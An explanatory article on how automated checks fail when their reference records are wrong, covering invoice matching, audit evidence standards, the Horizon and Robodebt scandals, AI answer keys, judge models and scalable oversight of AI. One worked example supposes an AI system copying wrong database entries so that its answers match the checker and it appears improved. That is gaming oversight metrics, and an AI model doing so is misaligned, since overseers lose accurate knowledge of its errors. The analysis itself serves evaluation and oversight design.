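# Automated oversight when the reference records cannot be trusted

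## What does an automated check compare, and how can its records be wrong?

An automated check compares an item with a reference record, which is data treated as true, and then passes or flags the item. The item may be a payment, an entry in a land register or an answer from a language model. The procedure that makes the comparison is called the checker. Accountants have relied on such checks for decades, and AI developers now use them to grade, train and monitor their models. The checker has no direct access to the facts in either field. If an item and its record disagree, the comparison alone can't show which is wrong, and both may be wrong even if they agree.

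### An invoice and an exam answer

The textbook case in accounting is the three-way match. Suppose a university orders 100 chairs at $80 each. Its purchasing office files a purchase order, its warehouse files a delivery note when the chairs arrive (American auditors call this a receiving report), and the supplier sends an invoice. A clerk or a program compares the three documents before the university pays. According to *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the documents need enough detail to compare the identity of the goods (down to stock number and grade), the quantities ordered, received and billed, the condition of the goods on arrival, and the unit price. If the warehouse counted only 90 chairs, the payment office reduces the invoice to 90 chairs.

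Much of the protection comes from having purchasing, the warehouse and the supplier each write one of the documents, so an inflated invoice passes only if the other two contain the same inflated figure. Rockefeller University's payment rule, *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches*, requires all three to agree for goods that pass through its receiving department. For consulting, repairs and other purchases without a receiving report, it compares only the order with the invoice, so the match doesn't show that a consultant did any work.

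Grading an AI system's answer is a similar comparison with fewer documents. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) describes a typical procedure. For multiple-choice questions, a short program searches the response for a letter and compares it with the answer key, and if it finds no letter, it marks the response wrong. In mathematics, the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 0.5 and 1/2. The program first strips out spaces, commas and dollar signs and looks for a match. A language model, called a judge model, then decides whether any of the responses that failed to match are equivalent to the key. The judge model in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) receives the problem, the key's answer and the candidate's answer, and is instructed to mark a wrong final answer as wrong even if the response contains a correct argument elsewhere.

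The answer key is the reference record here, and there is usually no second record to check it against. If the key lists B when the correct answer is C, a model that answers C fails and a model that answers B passes. In the two-stage procedure for mathematics, the judge model reviews only the responses that did not match the key, so it never sees an answer that repeats the key's mistake.

### Continuous auditing

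Checking every payment by hand is expensive. According to GAO, US agencies began in the 1960s to examine random samples of small invoices instead, and oversight gradually moved from single transactions to the systems that process them. Continuous auditing also addresses the problem of volume by having a computer run the auditor's tests every day, or with every transaction, rather than perhaps once a year by hand.

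The idea took shape in two designs in the late 1980s. *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 2018, a reprint of a 1989 paper) puts the auditor's code inside the audited system. While an application program does its ordinary work, sections of it called "embedded audit modules" continuously capture whatever an auditor would want to see. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018, a reprint of a 1991 article) describes the Continuous Process Auditing System (CPAS), which AT&T Bell Laboratories developed for internal auditors and which did not change the audited software. A Bell Labs paper on the same system, *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989), is dated 29 October 1989, so the two designs are about the same age.

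*CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) describes the AT&T system. A network carried copies of a billing system's existing management reports to the auditor's workstation, where software extracted a few numbers, such as how many bills were due, how many the system had held back because of serious data errors, and how many dollars it had billed. The software compared these numbers with preset standards and tested relations between them. For example, the dollars billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus the value of those that failed the data checks, adjusted for any change in the invoices held back. Vasarhelyi recommended several grades of alarm. The lowest was for faults in the audit system itself, and the highest warned top management of a crisis. He conceded that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set the thresholds well.

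Such a system flags exceptions, which violate a fixed rule, and anomalies, which depart from a statistical expectation. A billing total that breaks the equation is an exception. An unusually quiet Tuesday is an anomaly, and it may have an innocent explanation. Neither kind of flag draws on outside evidence. Every figure in the billing equation comes from the audited system's own reports, so a false figure that is consistent across all of them raises no flag.

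### Scalable oversight

AI researchers face a version of the same problem when they supervise AI systems whose work is too large in volume, or too hard, for people to check directly. They call this problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) stresses the difficulty, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) adds the cost of having humans repeatedly evaluate a system's behaviour. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) notes that such a method can be used to train a model to be honest or to catch a finished model in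 a falsehood. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, although nobody has verified that the overseeing models are themselves aligned. Yet in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found no documented case of a leading laboratory using debate-type protocols in production. They expect the volume of work to overwhelm human reviewers well before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand.

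### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker makes a mistake when it flags a correct item (a false alarm) or passes a wrong one (a miss). The invented figures below describe a checker that reviewed 1,000 invoices, 50 of them wrong.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoices | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Correct invoices | 60 (false alarms) | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

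Precision is the share of flagged items that are really wrong, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. Recall is the share of wrong items that the checker flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The checker gave the right verdict on 930 invoices, or 93%, but a program that passed every invoice would be right 95% of the time. When errors are rare, overall accuracy is a poor measure of a checker, so people who evaluate checkers usually report precision and recall.

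The term "false positive" can have a different meaning in the AI literature. In fraud detection it normally means a false alarm, but *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* uses it for a wrong answer that the grader accepted, which is a miss.

To fill in the table, an evaluator must know which 50 invoices are wrong. In practice, the evaluator has a known-error list, which contains the items somebody has already established to be wrong. Any real error missing from that list is counted as a correct invoice, which can distort both percentages.

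### Three jobs for one record

*Grading the Graders* (2026) proposes ranking AI graders by where their ground truth comes from and what their verdicts guarantee. What people use the ground truth for matters just as much, because a reference record can serve three purposes, and the same mistake in it does different damage in each.

The three-way match compares each item with a record, so a mistake in the record harms only the items that depend on that entry. If a purchase order wrongly lists a chair at $60, the checker stops one honest invoice, and someone resolves the problem by calling the supplier. A wrong price in the master price list does more harm because every order for that chair uses it, but orders for other products are unaffected.

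A record can also be the standard used to test the checker itself. *Rubricon* (2026) tests judge models by comparing their verdicts with those of human experts on more than 3,400 pairs of a response and a grading criterion. A mistake by the experts would change a judge model's score, and with it the decision to trust or replace the model, but not the model's later verdicts. The score would be too high if the model shared the experts' mistakes and too low if it was right where they were wrong. *Rubricon* also finds that its chosen model agreed with itself on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs. That figure does not depend on the experts' verdicts, but it measures only consistency, which can include repeating the same mistake.

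The third use of the records is to train a checker or a model. A model that learns a wrong pattern from faulty entries may apply it to items that no record covers, so errors can spread well beyond those entries.

One record often does more than one of these jobs. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the same graders that compute rewards during training also decide which answers are correct in the later evaluation. Anything false that a model learned from a grader would therefore count as a success in the test. As a partial safeguard, two more judge models from other model families regrade some of the answers. This can expose a quirk of the first judge, but it protects much less against a wrong answer in the key, because the other judges would read the same key.

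Bowman and colleagues adopted an experimental design called sandwiching, in which people without expertise try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do. The participants may not consult experts, who only score the result at the end. For a first trial, the researchers replaced the experts with the existing answer keys of two sets of multiple-choice questions. People who could question an unreliable AI assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points. The participants never saw the keys, so wrong entries could not have misled them, but each wrong entry could have shifted a participant's score by up to one percentage point because each person answered only 100 questions.

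### Five kinds of fault

The simplest fault is a missing entry. If a warehouse worker unloads a pallet, gets called away and never files the delivery note, the goods are on the shelf but not in the record. Image collections used to train and test computer vision have the same fault. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) shows photographs from four datasets in which human annotators left objects unmarked. When a program correctly finds one of these objects, its score falls. An answer key can also omit valid answers to a question it does cover. *SALUS* (2026) reports 166 errors in a test of whether AI systems can turn plain questions into database queries. In 134 of them, the key's query did not answer the question. In 14, the question had more than one valid reading, and the key had a correct answer for one reading but lacked the other acceptable answers.

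Records can also contain random mistakes, such as when a tired clerk types 1,900 instead of 1,090. These mistakes can be too high or too low and can affect any supplier, so over thousands of entries they tend to cancel out in the totals. But that doesn't help a supplier whose invoice the checker has stopped because of one of them.

Other mistakes all run in one direction. If the warehouse scale reads two kilos heavy, every delivery is recorded as two kilos too heavy, and collecting more deliveries does not help. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large collection of scanned documents sorted by type, found that about 10.5% were mislabelled. The rate was 31% among documents labelled as letters and 6% among those labelled as memos. The errors in the letter category clustered at its border with memos, which suggests that memos were mislabelled as letters much more often than the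 reverse. The auditors acknowledge that their criteria often leave that border unclear, so part of the 31% depends on where one draws it. Even so, a checker trained on these labels would learn a consistent tendency to label memos as letters.

A stale entry was once correct but is now out of date, such as a December price left in a purchasing system after the supplier raised its prices in January. Copies have a related problem when corrections to the original don't reach them. Bowman and colleagues found recurring formatting errors in one of their question sets. Its maintainers fixed the most systematic ones, but anyone who had downloaded the set earlier still had the old version. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces mistakes from well-known test sets into later sets built from them, sometimes through many generated variants. The mistakes carried over because the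 builders assumed the original labels were correct.

The last kind of fault is forgery. A warehouse employee signs for 100 chairs that never came and splits the money with the supplier. Unlike the other faults, a forgery is made to pass the check. The forger knows which fields the program compares and makes sure they agree, so the payment goes through. The same program would stop payment for an honest delivery with a typing error in its record.

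Auditors call a wrong figure in financial statements a misstatement, whether it came from a mistake or from fraud. A single entry rarely shows which it was, because a mistyped 1,900 looks the same as a forged one. Auditors need a second source or a pattern across many entries to tell them apart, so they test the records as well as the items they check against those records.

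## How do auditors decide whether records are fit to test against?

Auditing standards set conditions that information must meet before an auditor may base a conclusion on it. For companies listed in the United States, these conditions are in *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB writes the rules for auditing these companies and inspects the firms that do the audits. The standard defines evidence as all the information the auditor uses to reach an opinion, including information that contradicts the company's managers.

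Audit evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of a misstatement is higher, and less when the evidence is better. But under AS 1105, more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, just as repeated weighing doesn't correct a faulty scale.

The quality of evidence depends on its relevance and reliability. Relevance depends on how directly a procedure tests the claim at issue, whether it looks for amounts that are too high or too low, when the auditor performs it, and how detailed the information is. A bank balance from June is weak evidence of the balance in December, and a national sales total can't show what one shop sold. Reliability depends on where the information came from and how the auditor got it. The PCAOB's staff guidance *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External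 Sources* (2021) treats the two as interrelated, because a source may be strong on one and weak on the other, as when an accurate record doesn't bear on the claim being tested.

### Ranking evidence by source

Under AS 1105, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company rather than from inside it, when the auditor obtains it directly rather than through someone else, and when it is an original document rather than a copy or scan. The reliability of a copy or scan depends on how carefully the company made and kept it.

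Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that a company has $2 million in the bank. The best evidence is a reply sent directly from the bank to the auditor. A bank statement forwarded by the company is weaker because someone there could have altered it, and the company's own ledger is weaker still. The source's knowledge matters as much as its independence. A customer who keeps no accounts is independent of the company but may not know how much they owe it. A bank's reply is also the best evidence only if it really came from the bank, and fraudsters have forged such replies.

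Some kinds of evidence are limited even when their source is reliable. Watching employees count stock shows only what happened during the count, and people may count more carefully when an auditor is watching. Asking employees questions is part of every audit, but their answers alone aren't enough to support a conclusion.

If evidence from one source conflicts with evidence from another, or the auditor doubts the reliability of some information, AS 1105 requires further work to resolve the matter rather than relying on the ranking alone. The auditor must also consider whether the problem affects other parts of the audit. Auditors don't have to be experts in spotting forged documents, but they must change their plans when there are signs of forgery.

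### Data that the company produces

Most of the data in an audit comes from the company under audit. Before using it, the auditor must test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them. These include general controls, such as limits on who can change a program, and automated controls inside a program, such as a rule that rejects a second invoice with the same number. The auditor must also judge whether the data is precise and detailed enough for the purpose.

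Accuracy and completeness can fail separately. Suppose an auditor asks for a list of all customer invoices more than 90 days overdue, and an employee writes a database query that accidentally leaves out one subsidiary. Every invoice on the list is genuine and every amount is right, but the auditor can't rely on the list to estimate how much the company will fail to collect. Researchers who tried continuous auditing on a hospital operator's procurement data had to filter the data before testing it.

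AS 1105 dates from 2010. The PCAOB amended it in 2024 because auditors had begun to run software over whole sets of transactions, a practice it calls technology-assisted analysis. The PCAOB says the changes should make it less likely that an auditor who uses such software signs a report without enough evidence. *Amendments Related to Certain Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* reports that PCAOB inspections had already found auditors breaking the rules in this area.

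The main addition, paragraph .10A, covers electronic information that a company received from outside and then gave to its auditor, such as a file of bank transactions. The auditor must find out where the company got the information and what it did with it. The auditor must then test whether the company modified the information, or test the controls over receiving, storing and processing it. Auditors can therefore no longer place much trust in such a file just because it came from outside. The amendments also emphasize controls over information technology and the importance of appropriate detail, according to the Federal Register notice (2024).

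The PCAOB adopted the changes on 12 June 2024, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved them that August. They apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, a date PCAOB (2025) restated in a policy statement on paragraph .10A. For companies whose fiscal year is the calendar year, they first apply to the audit of 2026.

Most other countries base their rules on the International Standards on Auditing. ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence, also requires auditors to evaluate the accuracy and completeness of company data where necessary. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, or IAASB (2026), is revising ISA 500 and released a new draft on 5 August 2026, together with drafts on two related standards. The package includes a new definition of audit evidence for what IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* calls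 "today's digital environment". Comments are due by 15 December 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the fourth quarter of 2027 for the final standards. The existing ISA 500 stays in force until then.

### Testing for accuracy and completeness

To illustrate the practical tests, suppose staff at a university warehouse fill in a numbered delivery note whenever goods arrive, and an accounts clerk enters each note in a ledger. The invented figures below cover one week.

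| Delivery note | Value on the note | Value in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 501 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 502 | $1,090 | $1,900 |
| 503 | $2,400 | no entry |
| 504 | no note on file | $3,000 |
| 505 | no note on file | no entry |
| 506 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Total | $12,990 | $14,400 |

There was also a delivery of lamps worth $700. The worker who unloaded them got called away before taking a form, so the delivery has no number.

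To check whether the ledger entries are real, an auditor starts from the ledger and looks for the document behind each one, which is called vouching. It shows that entry 502 has the wrong amount and that entry 504 has no delivery note. The $3,000 in entry 504 may be a fictitious purchase, or the note may have been lost, so the auditor has to look further. Vouching doesn't reveal the missing entry for note 503, because nothing in the ledger leads to that note.

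To find that omission, the auditor has to work in the opposite direction, from the warehouse's file of notes to the ledger. This test, called tracing, reveals the missing $2,400 and, again, the wrong amount for 502. It misses entry 504 because there is no note to start from.

Control totals are a quicker comparison. Before the clerk starts, someone counts the notes and adds up their values, and afterwards compares both figures with the ledger. Here the count matches, with four notes and four entries, even though the ledger omits one delivery and includes an entry that has no note. The dollar totals differ by $1,410, which is the $810 typing error plus the unsupported $3,000, less the missing $2,400. If the unsupported entry had been for $1,590, the dollar totals would have matched too. Control totals can show that something is wrong, but matching totals don't prove that the entries match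 the notes.

A search for gaps in the numbering would reveal that note 505 is missing. Vouching and tracing would not, because the note is in neither the warehouse file nor the ledger. The gap doesn't show whether the missing form recorded a delivery or was thrown away because of a spelling mistake. The test also works only if someone numbers every delivery before the paperwork can go missing, so it would miss the lamps, which never had a number.

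To find the lamps, the auditor needs a record made by someone outside the university. The lamp supplier's statement will probably list them because the supplier wants its $700. Comparing the ledger with such a statement and explaining every difference is called a reconciliation. Some differences are innocent, such as a payment the university has sent but the supplier hasn't yet received. Because the supplier wants to be paid, its statement is good evidence of unpaid deliveries but much weaker evidence of a credit it owes the university.

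### Why a larger sample doesn't find missing entries

Vouching can't find the delivery on note 503, however many ledger entries the auditor checks, because that delivery isn't in the ledger. A larger random sample improves the chance of selection only for deliveries that were recorded. Automation has made it easy to test every recorded transaction in an account, and AS 1105 allows this. But the auditor can't conclude that the test covers every transaction that took place unless somebody has separately established that the record is complete.

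AS 1105 reflects the difference by separating two claims that a company's managers make in its accounts. The first is that the recorded assets exist and the recorded transactions occurred, and the second is that the accounts include every transaction that belongs in them. Vouching tests only the first claim. To test for completeness, auditors have to start outside the ledger, with sources such as delivery notes, suppliers or the goods on the shelves.

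The direction of testing matters most where a company would gain from an omission. Managers may invent sales or leave out debts to make their company look healthier, and vouching can catch only the invented sales. To find missing debts, auditors check whether payments made in the weeks after the year end were for goods that arrived before it. A bill paid in January for chairs delivered in December should appear among the debts at the end of December. This works because most suppliers eventually insist on payment, but it can miss debts that are still unpaid when the auditor looks.

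### How often auditors skip these tests

Auditors often do too little to check whether records are fit to test against. In 17% of the deficiencies that PCAOB inspectors identified in their 2021 and 2022 inspections, auditors had not sufficiently tested the accuracy and completeness of company information or other data, or the controls over it. Radical Compliance's *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence* summarizes the regulator's advice as understanding where the data came from.

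The figure is a share of deficiencies, so it doesn't mean that auditors neglected the data in 17% of audits. One audit can have several deficiencies, and inspectors choose many of the audits they review because those look risky. A deficiency also means that the auditor lacked evidence about the data, and the data itself may have been fine. Still, these auditors had a written duty to test their data and knew that an inspector might read their files. Many organisations that rely on computer records have no such duty, and two of them took large sums from people based on records they had not properly tested.

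### Horizon

Britain's state-owned Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Most branches were run by subpostmasters, who were self-employed and had to cover certain losses themselves. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have, and the subpostmaster counted what was there. If the count was lower, the Post Office treated the difference as a shortfall and usually demanded the money.

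A shortfall shows only that two figures disagree. Someone may have stolen or miscounted cash, or the system may have recorded a transaction that never happened. The Post Office repeatedly treated shortfalls as proof of a real loss. It prosecuted hundreds of postmasters and employees for theft and fraud based on Horizon's figures, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published by Bentham's Gaze. Some went to prison, and others paid fines or lost property.

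In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)*, Mr Justice Fraser found that errors in the Horizon software could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. One of the faults is named after Dalmellington, a town in Scotland, where a manager moved £8,000 in cash from one branch to another in 2015. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so the receiving branch appeared to have £32,000 when only £8,000 had arrived, a false shortfall of £24,000. Vouching would have exposed the error, since three of the four entries did not correspond to any cash transfer.

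Auditing standards are useful for seeing what was missing from the Post Office's prosecutions, although they did not govern them. Horizon was the Post Office's own system, and the Post Office was claiming the money and often prosecuting too. On the auditors' ranking, figures from such a source are weak evidence unless somebody has tested them. The controls were also poor. Fraser found that Fujitsu employees could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. When subpostmasters insisted that they had taken nothing, they contradicted Horizon's figures, and an auditor would have had to do further work to resolve the conflict.

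In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. Horizon's reliability had been essential to those prosecutions, and there was no independent evidence that any money had gone missing. The court also condemned the Post Office for failing to investigate and to disclose what it knew about problems with the system. An older branch program called Capture may have caused similar injustices. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for its users, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that Capture relied on corrupted floppy disks and that the first Capture case was on its way to the Court of Appeal.

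### The presumption that computers work

English law had made such prosecutions easier. Under a rule developed by judges, courts presume that mechanical instruments, including computers, were in order at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary, as Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty*. Until 2000, section 69 of an earlier law required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* (2025). After section 69 was repealed, the older presumption applied again.

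Auditing standards require an auditor to test a company's data before using it, whereas a prosecutor can use a computer record untested until the defence raises a doubt about it. Mason notes in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that the threshold for raising a doubt is low in principle, and that if the challenge succeeds, the prosecution must prove the record's integrity. But a defendant who has never seen the system's error logs may have little basis for a challenge.

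People disagree about how much the presumption contributed to the Horizon convictions. Bentham's Gaze reports that the Post Office relied on it, but GoActuary's *On Trusting Technology* includes a journalist's caveat that, to their knowledge, nobody ever quoted it in a subpostmaster's case. Both could be right, because a court that accepts a printout without question is applying the presumption without naming it. The Ministry of Justice asked for views in January 2025, and according to the minister Baroness Levitt, respondents disagreed about whether there was a problem at all. Some blamed the Horizon convictions mainly on prosecutors who withheld information. The presumption could still have contributed, since withheld information does most harm when the defendant has to find the fault.

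Attempts to change the law in 2026 failed. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69, which appears in Parallel Parliament's February transcript, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). On 10 March she proposed a milder version that would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

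Levitt replied, in Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026), that an estimated 90% of criminal cases involve computer evidence from the prosecution. Most of it is uncontroversial, such as security camera footage or hospital notes. Levitt argued that without the presumption, defence lawyers would make the prosecution prove that every device had worked. In rape and domestic abuse cases, this could mean asking foreign social media companies for statements that British police can't compel them to give. The milder amendment partly met this objection by allowing unchallenged evidence, though defence lawyers could still challenge evidence tactically. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, pointed out that France, Germany and India all demand more proof of reliability and their criminal courts still function.

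Parallel Parliament records that Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after Levitt agreed to keep working on the problem. Arbuthnot understood that the government meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, and said that this would leave the presumption in place. The committee that writes the rules did not discuss computer evidence at its June meeting, but it did agree that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for judge-made law (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, 2026). If the same limit applies to computer evidence, new rules could make a record easier to challenge but could not abolish the presumption.

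### Robodebt

Horizon's records were sometimes false, but in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government drew false conclusions from records that were often correct. Its welfare agency, Centrelink, paid benefits by the fortnight and reduced them based on what the person earned in that fortnight. To find overpayments, Centrelink compared the earnings people had declared with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match, it asked the person to explain. If the person didn't respond or couldn't produce old payslips, a program often divided the annual income evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefits.

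For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then lose the job and draw benefits for the other 13 while earning nothing. If the tax record doesn't give dates of employment narrower than the full year, averaging spreads the A$26,000 total over all 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have earned A$1,000 in each, including those on benefits.

The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Earnings of A$1,000 would cut it by A$450, to A$50. The program would calculate an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850, even though Centrelink had not overpaid this person at all.

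Now compare someone who secretly earned A$2,000 a fortnight while drawing benefits for half the year and had no income in the other half.

| | Honest claimant | Dishonest claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight off benefits | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Annual income | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Average per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| True overpayment | A$0 | A$6,500 |
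| Overpayment by averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

The program would send both people the same bill, charging the honest claimant for a debt that doesn't exist and undercharging the dishonest one by A$650. Checking the tax records more carefully couldn't prevent this, because the annual total is the same for both. Averaging is safe for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people who draw benefits for part of a year do so because their income has changed.

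In the terms of AS 1105, the tax record was reliable but not detailed enough to be relevant to a particular fortnight. Payslips had that detail, and Centrelink's staff had earlier used their powers to get such information from employers. Under Robodebt, the agency left the task of getting it largely to the people it was billing, some of whom had to find payslips from jobs they had left years before.

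In November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for one such debt, and the Federal Court declared the demand invalid. In a 2021 judgment approving a class action settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)*, Justice Murphy said the government had used averaging to unlawfully claim at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. The government had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow the agency to calculate debts this way.

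## How do faulty records distort what a checker appears to catch?

A small share of wrong records can produce most of a checker's flags, and an incomplete list of known errors can make a poor checker score higher than a good one.

### Comparing items with a faulty record

Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 delivery notes, reports the quantity on each, and gets 1% of them wrong. A checker compares every answer with a warehouse database in which 3% of the quantities are wrong and flags any difference. Assume for now that the two sets of mistakes are independent and that the AI system and the database never give the same wrong number for a note.

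The checker flags all 100 wrong answers, including the three or so whose database entry is also wrong. It also flags 297 correct answers, because 3% of the other 9,900 notes have a wrong database entry. Recall is therefore 100%, but precision is only 25%, because just 100 of the 397 flags mark wrong answers.

Precision here depends on how the error rate of the records compares with that of the answers, so a database accurate enough to check one AI system may be too inaccurate to check a better one. If only 1% of the database entries were wrong, about half of the flags would be genuine. But if the AI system improved until it got only 0.1% of the notes wrong, the original database would produce about 310 flags, only 10 of them genuine.

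Now suppose the AI system sometimes looks up a quantity in the database instead of reading the note, and 60 of its 100 wrong answers are copies of wrong entries. Those 60 match the database, so the checker passes them. It still flags the other 40, along with about 239 correct answers. Recall falls to 40% and precision to 14%. The true error rate is still 1%, but someone who saw only the flags would think the AI system had improved, because there are now 279 flags instead of 397, and the answers match the database 97.2% of the time instead of 96.0%.

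### Scoring a checker against an incomplete list

A known-error list causes a different problem, because the evaluator uses it to score the checker after it has run. Suppose a ledger of 10,000 entries contains 500 errors, and a third of them (167) are on the list. A checker flags 90% of the errors and 5% of the correct entries, or 450 errors and 475 correct entries. Its true precision is 450 out of 925, or 49%. An evaluator who has only the list can confirm 150 of the flags and counts the other 775 as false alarms, although 300 of them are real errors, so the measured precision is 16%.

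Measured recall is 150 out of 167, or 90%, which is correct because this checker catches listed and unlisted errors at the same rate. Many checkers won't. The listed errors are the ones somebody found, so they may be easier to catch, and a checker trained on them may do best on similar errors. Much accounting fraud, for example, is probably never listed.

Suppose a second checker also flags 90% of the listed errors and 5% of the correct entries, but only 30% of the unlisted errors.

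| | First checker | Second checker |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors flagged | 450 | 250 |
| Correct entries flagged | 475 | 475 |
| Measured recall | 90% | 90% |
| True recall | 90% | 50% |
| Measured precision | 16% | 21% |
| True precision | 49% | 34% |

The second checker has the same measured recall as the first and higher measured precision, even though it catches 200 fewer errors. Its measured precision is higher because it raises fewer flags that the evaluator can't confirm.

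Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, studied data of this kind, in which some items have a confirmed label and the rest have none. One of their examples comes from biology, where an experiment can show that a protein has a certain function, but a failed experiment doesn't show that it lacks one. They give a formula for true precision that uses recall, which the evaluator can read off the list if the listed errors are a fair sample of all errors:

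true precision = share of items that are really wrong × recall ÷ share of items flagged

For the first checker, this is 5% × 90% ÷ 9.25%, which gives the correct 49%. For the second checker, an evaluator would use the measured recall of 90% and get 62%. The true figure is 34%, so the corrected estimate is further off than the uncorrected 21%.

Jain and colleagues tested their correction formulas on 12 public datasets by hiding the labels of most items. They chose at random which items kept a label, so the labeled items were a fair sample. Their results support the formulas for fair samples, but a list of frauds that investigators happened to catch may not be one. The formulas also require an estimate of how many errors there really are.

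A list of errors can also include entries that are actually correct. The first checker would flag only 5% of these, so if they made up a tenth of the list, its measured recall would fall to 81.5%. Each correct entry it passed would be counted as a missed error.

### The general formula

Medical researchers have worked out the general case because they face it when they evaluate new diagnostic tests. They would like to compare a new test with a gold standard, a method that is always right about who has the disease, but often they have only an older test that makes mistakes. They call recall "sensitivity" and usually report it with specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears.

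Let *e* be the share of items that are really wrong. The checker flags a share *R* of the wrong items (its recall) and a share *F* of the correct ones. The reference, which might be a human reviewer, marks a share *r* of the wrong items and a share *f* of the correct ones as wrong.

The derivation assumes conditional independence, which means that once you know whether an item is really wrong, the reference's verdict gives you no further information about whether the checker flagged it. The two will still often agree, because both depend on whether the item is wrong, but their mistakes coincide only by chance.

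Under this assumption, the items that both the checker and the reference call wrong consist of a share *e·r·R* of all items that really are wrong and a share *(1 − e)·f·F* that are correct. The reference marks a share *e·r + (1 − e)·f* as wrong in total. Apparent recall is the fraction of those marked items that the checker flagged:

apparent recall = [*e·r·R* + (1 − *e*)·*f·F*] ÷ [*e·r* + (1 − *e*)·*f*]

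*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives the same formula in terms of patient counts. If *q* is the share of the reference's marked items that are really wrong, the formula for apparent recall becomes *qR* + (1 − *q*)*F*, a weighted average of the checker's true recall *R* and its false-alarm rate *F*. Any checker worth using flags wrong items more often than correct ones, so its apparent recall can't exceed its true recall as long as the errors are independent.

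Similar reasoning gives a formula for precision. If *P* is the checker's true precision, its apparent precision is *Pr* + (1 − *P*)*f*.

The checker in the earlier invoice example flagged 40 of the 50 wrong invoices and 60 of the 950 correct ones, for a recall of 80% and a precision of 40%. Suppose the evaluator's reference labels come from a careful reviewer who catches 90% of the wrong invoices and mislabels 4% of the correct ones. The reviewer marks 83 invoices as wrong, but 38 of them are correct. The checker flagged 36 of the 45 that are really wrong and, by chance, about two of the 38 correct ones. Its apparent recall is about 38 out of 83, or 46%. Its apparent precision barely changes, at 38%.

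The reviewer's few false alarms cause most of the error in apparent recall because correct invoices are so common. If half of the invoices were wrong, the same checker and reviewer would produce an apparent recall of 77%. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows that an imperfect reference makes recall vary with how common errors are, although recall is supposed to be unaffected by this. Equally good checkers may therefore get different scores when tested on different collections of items.

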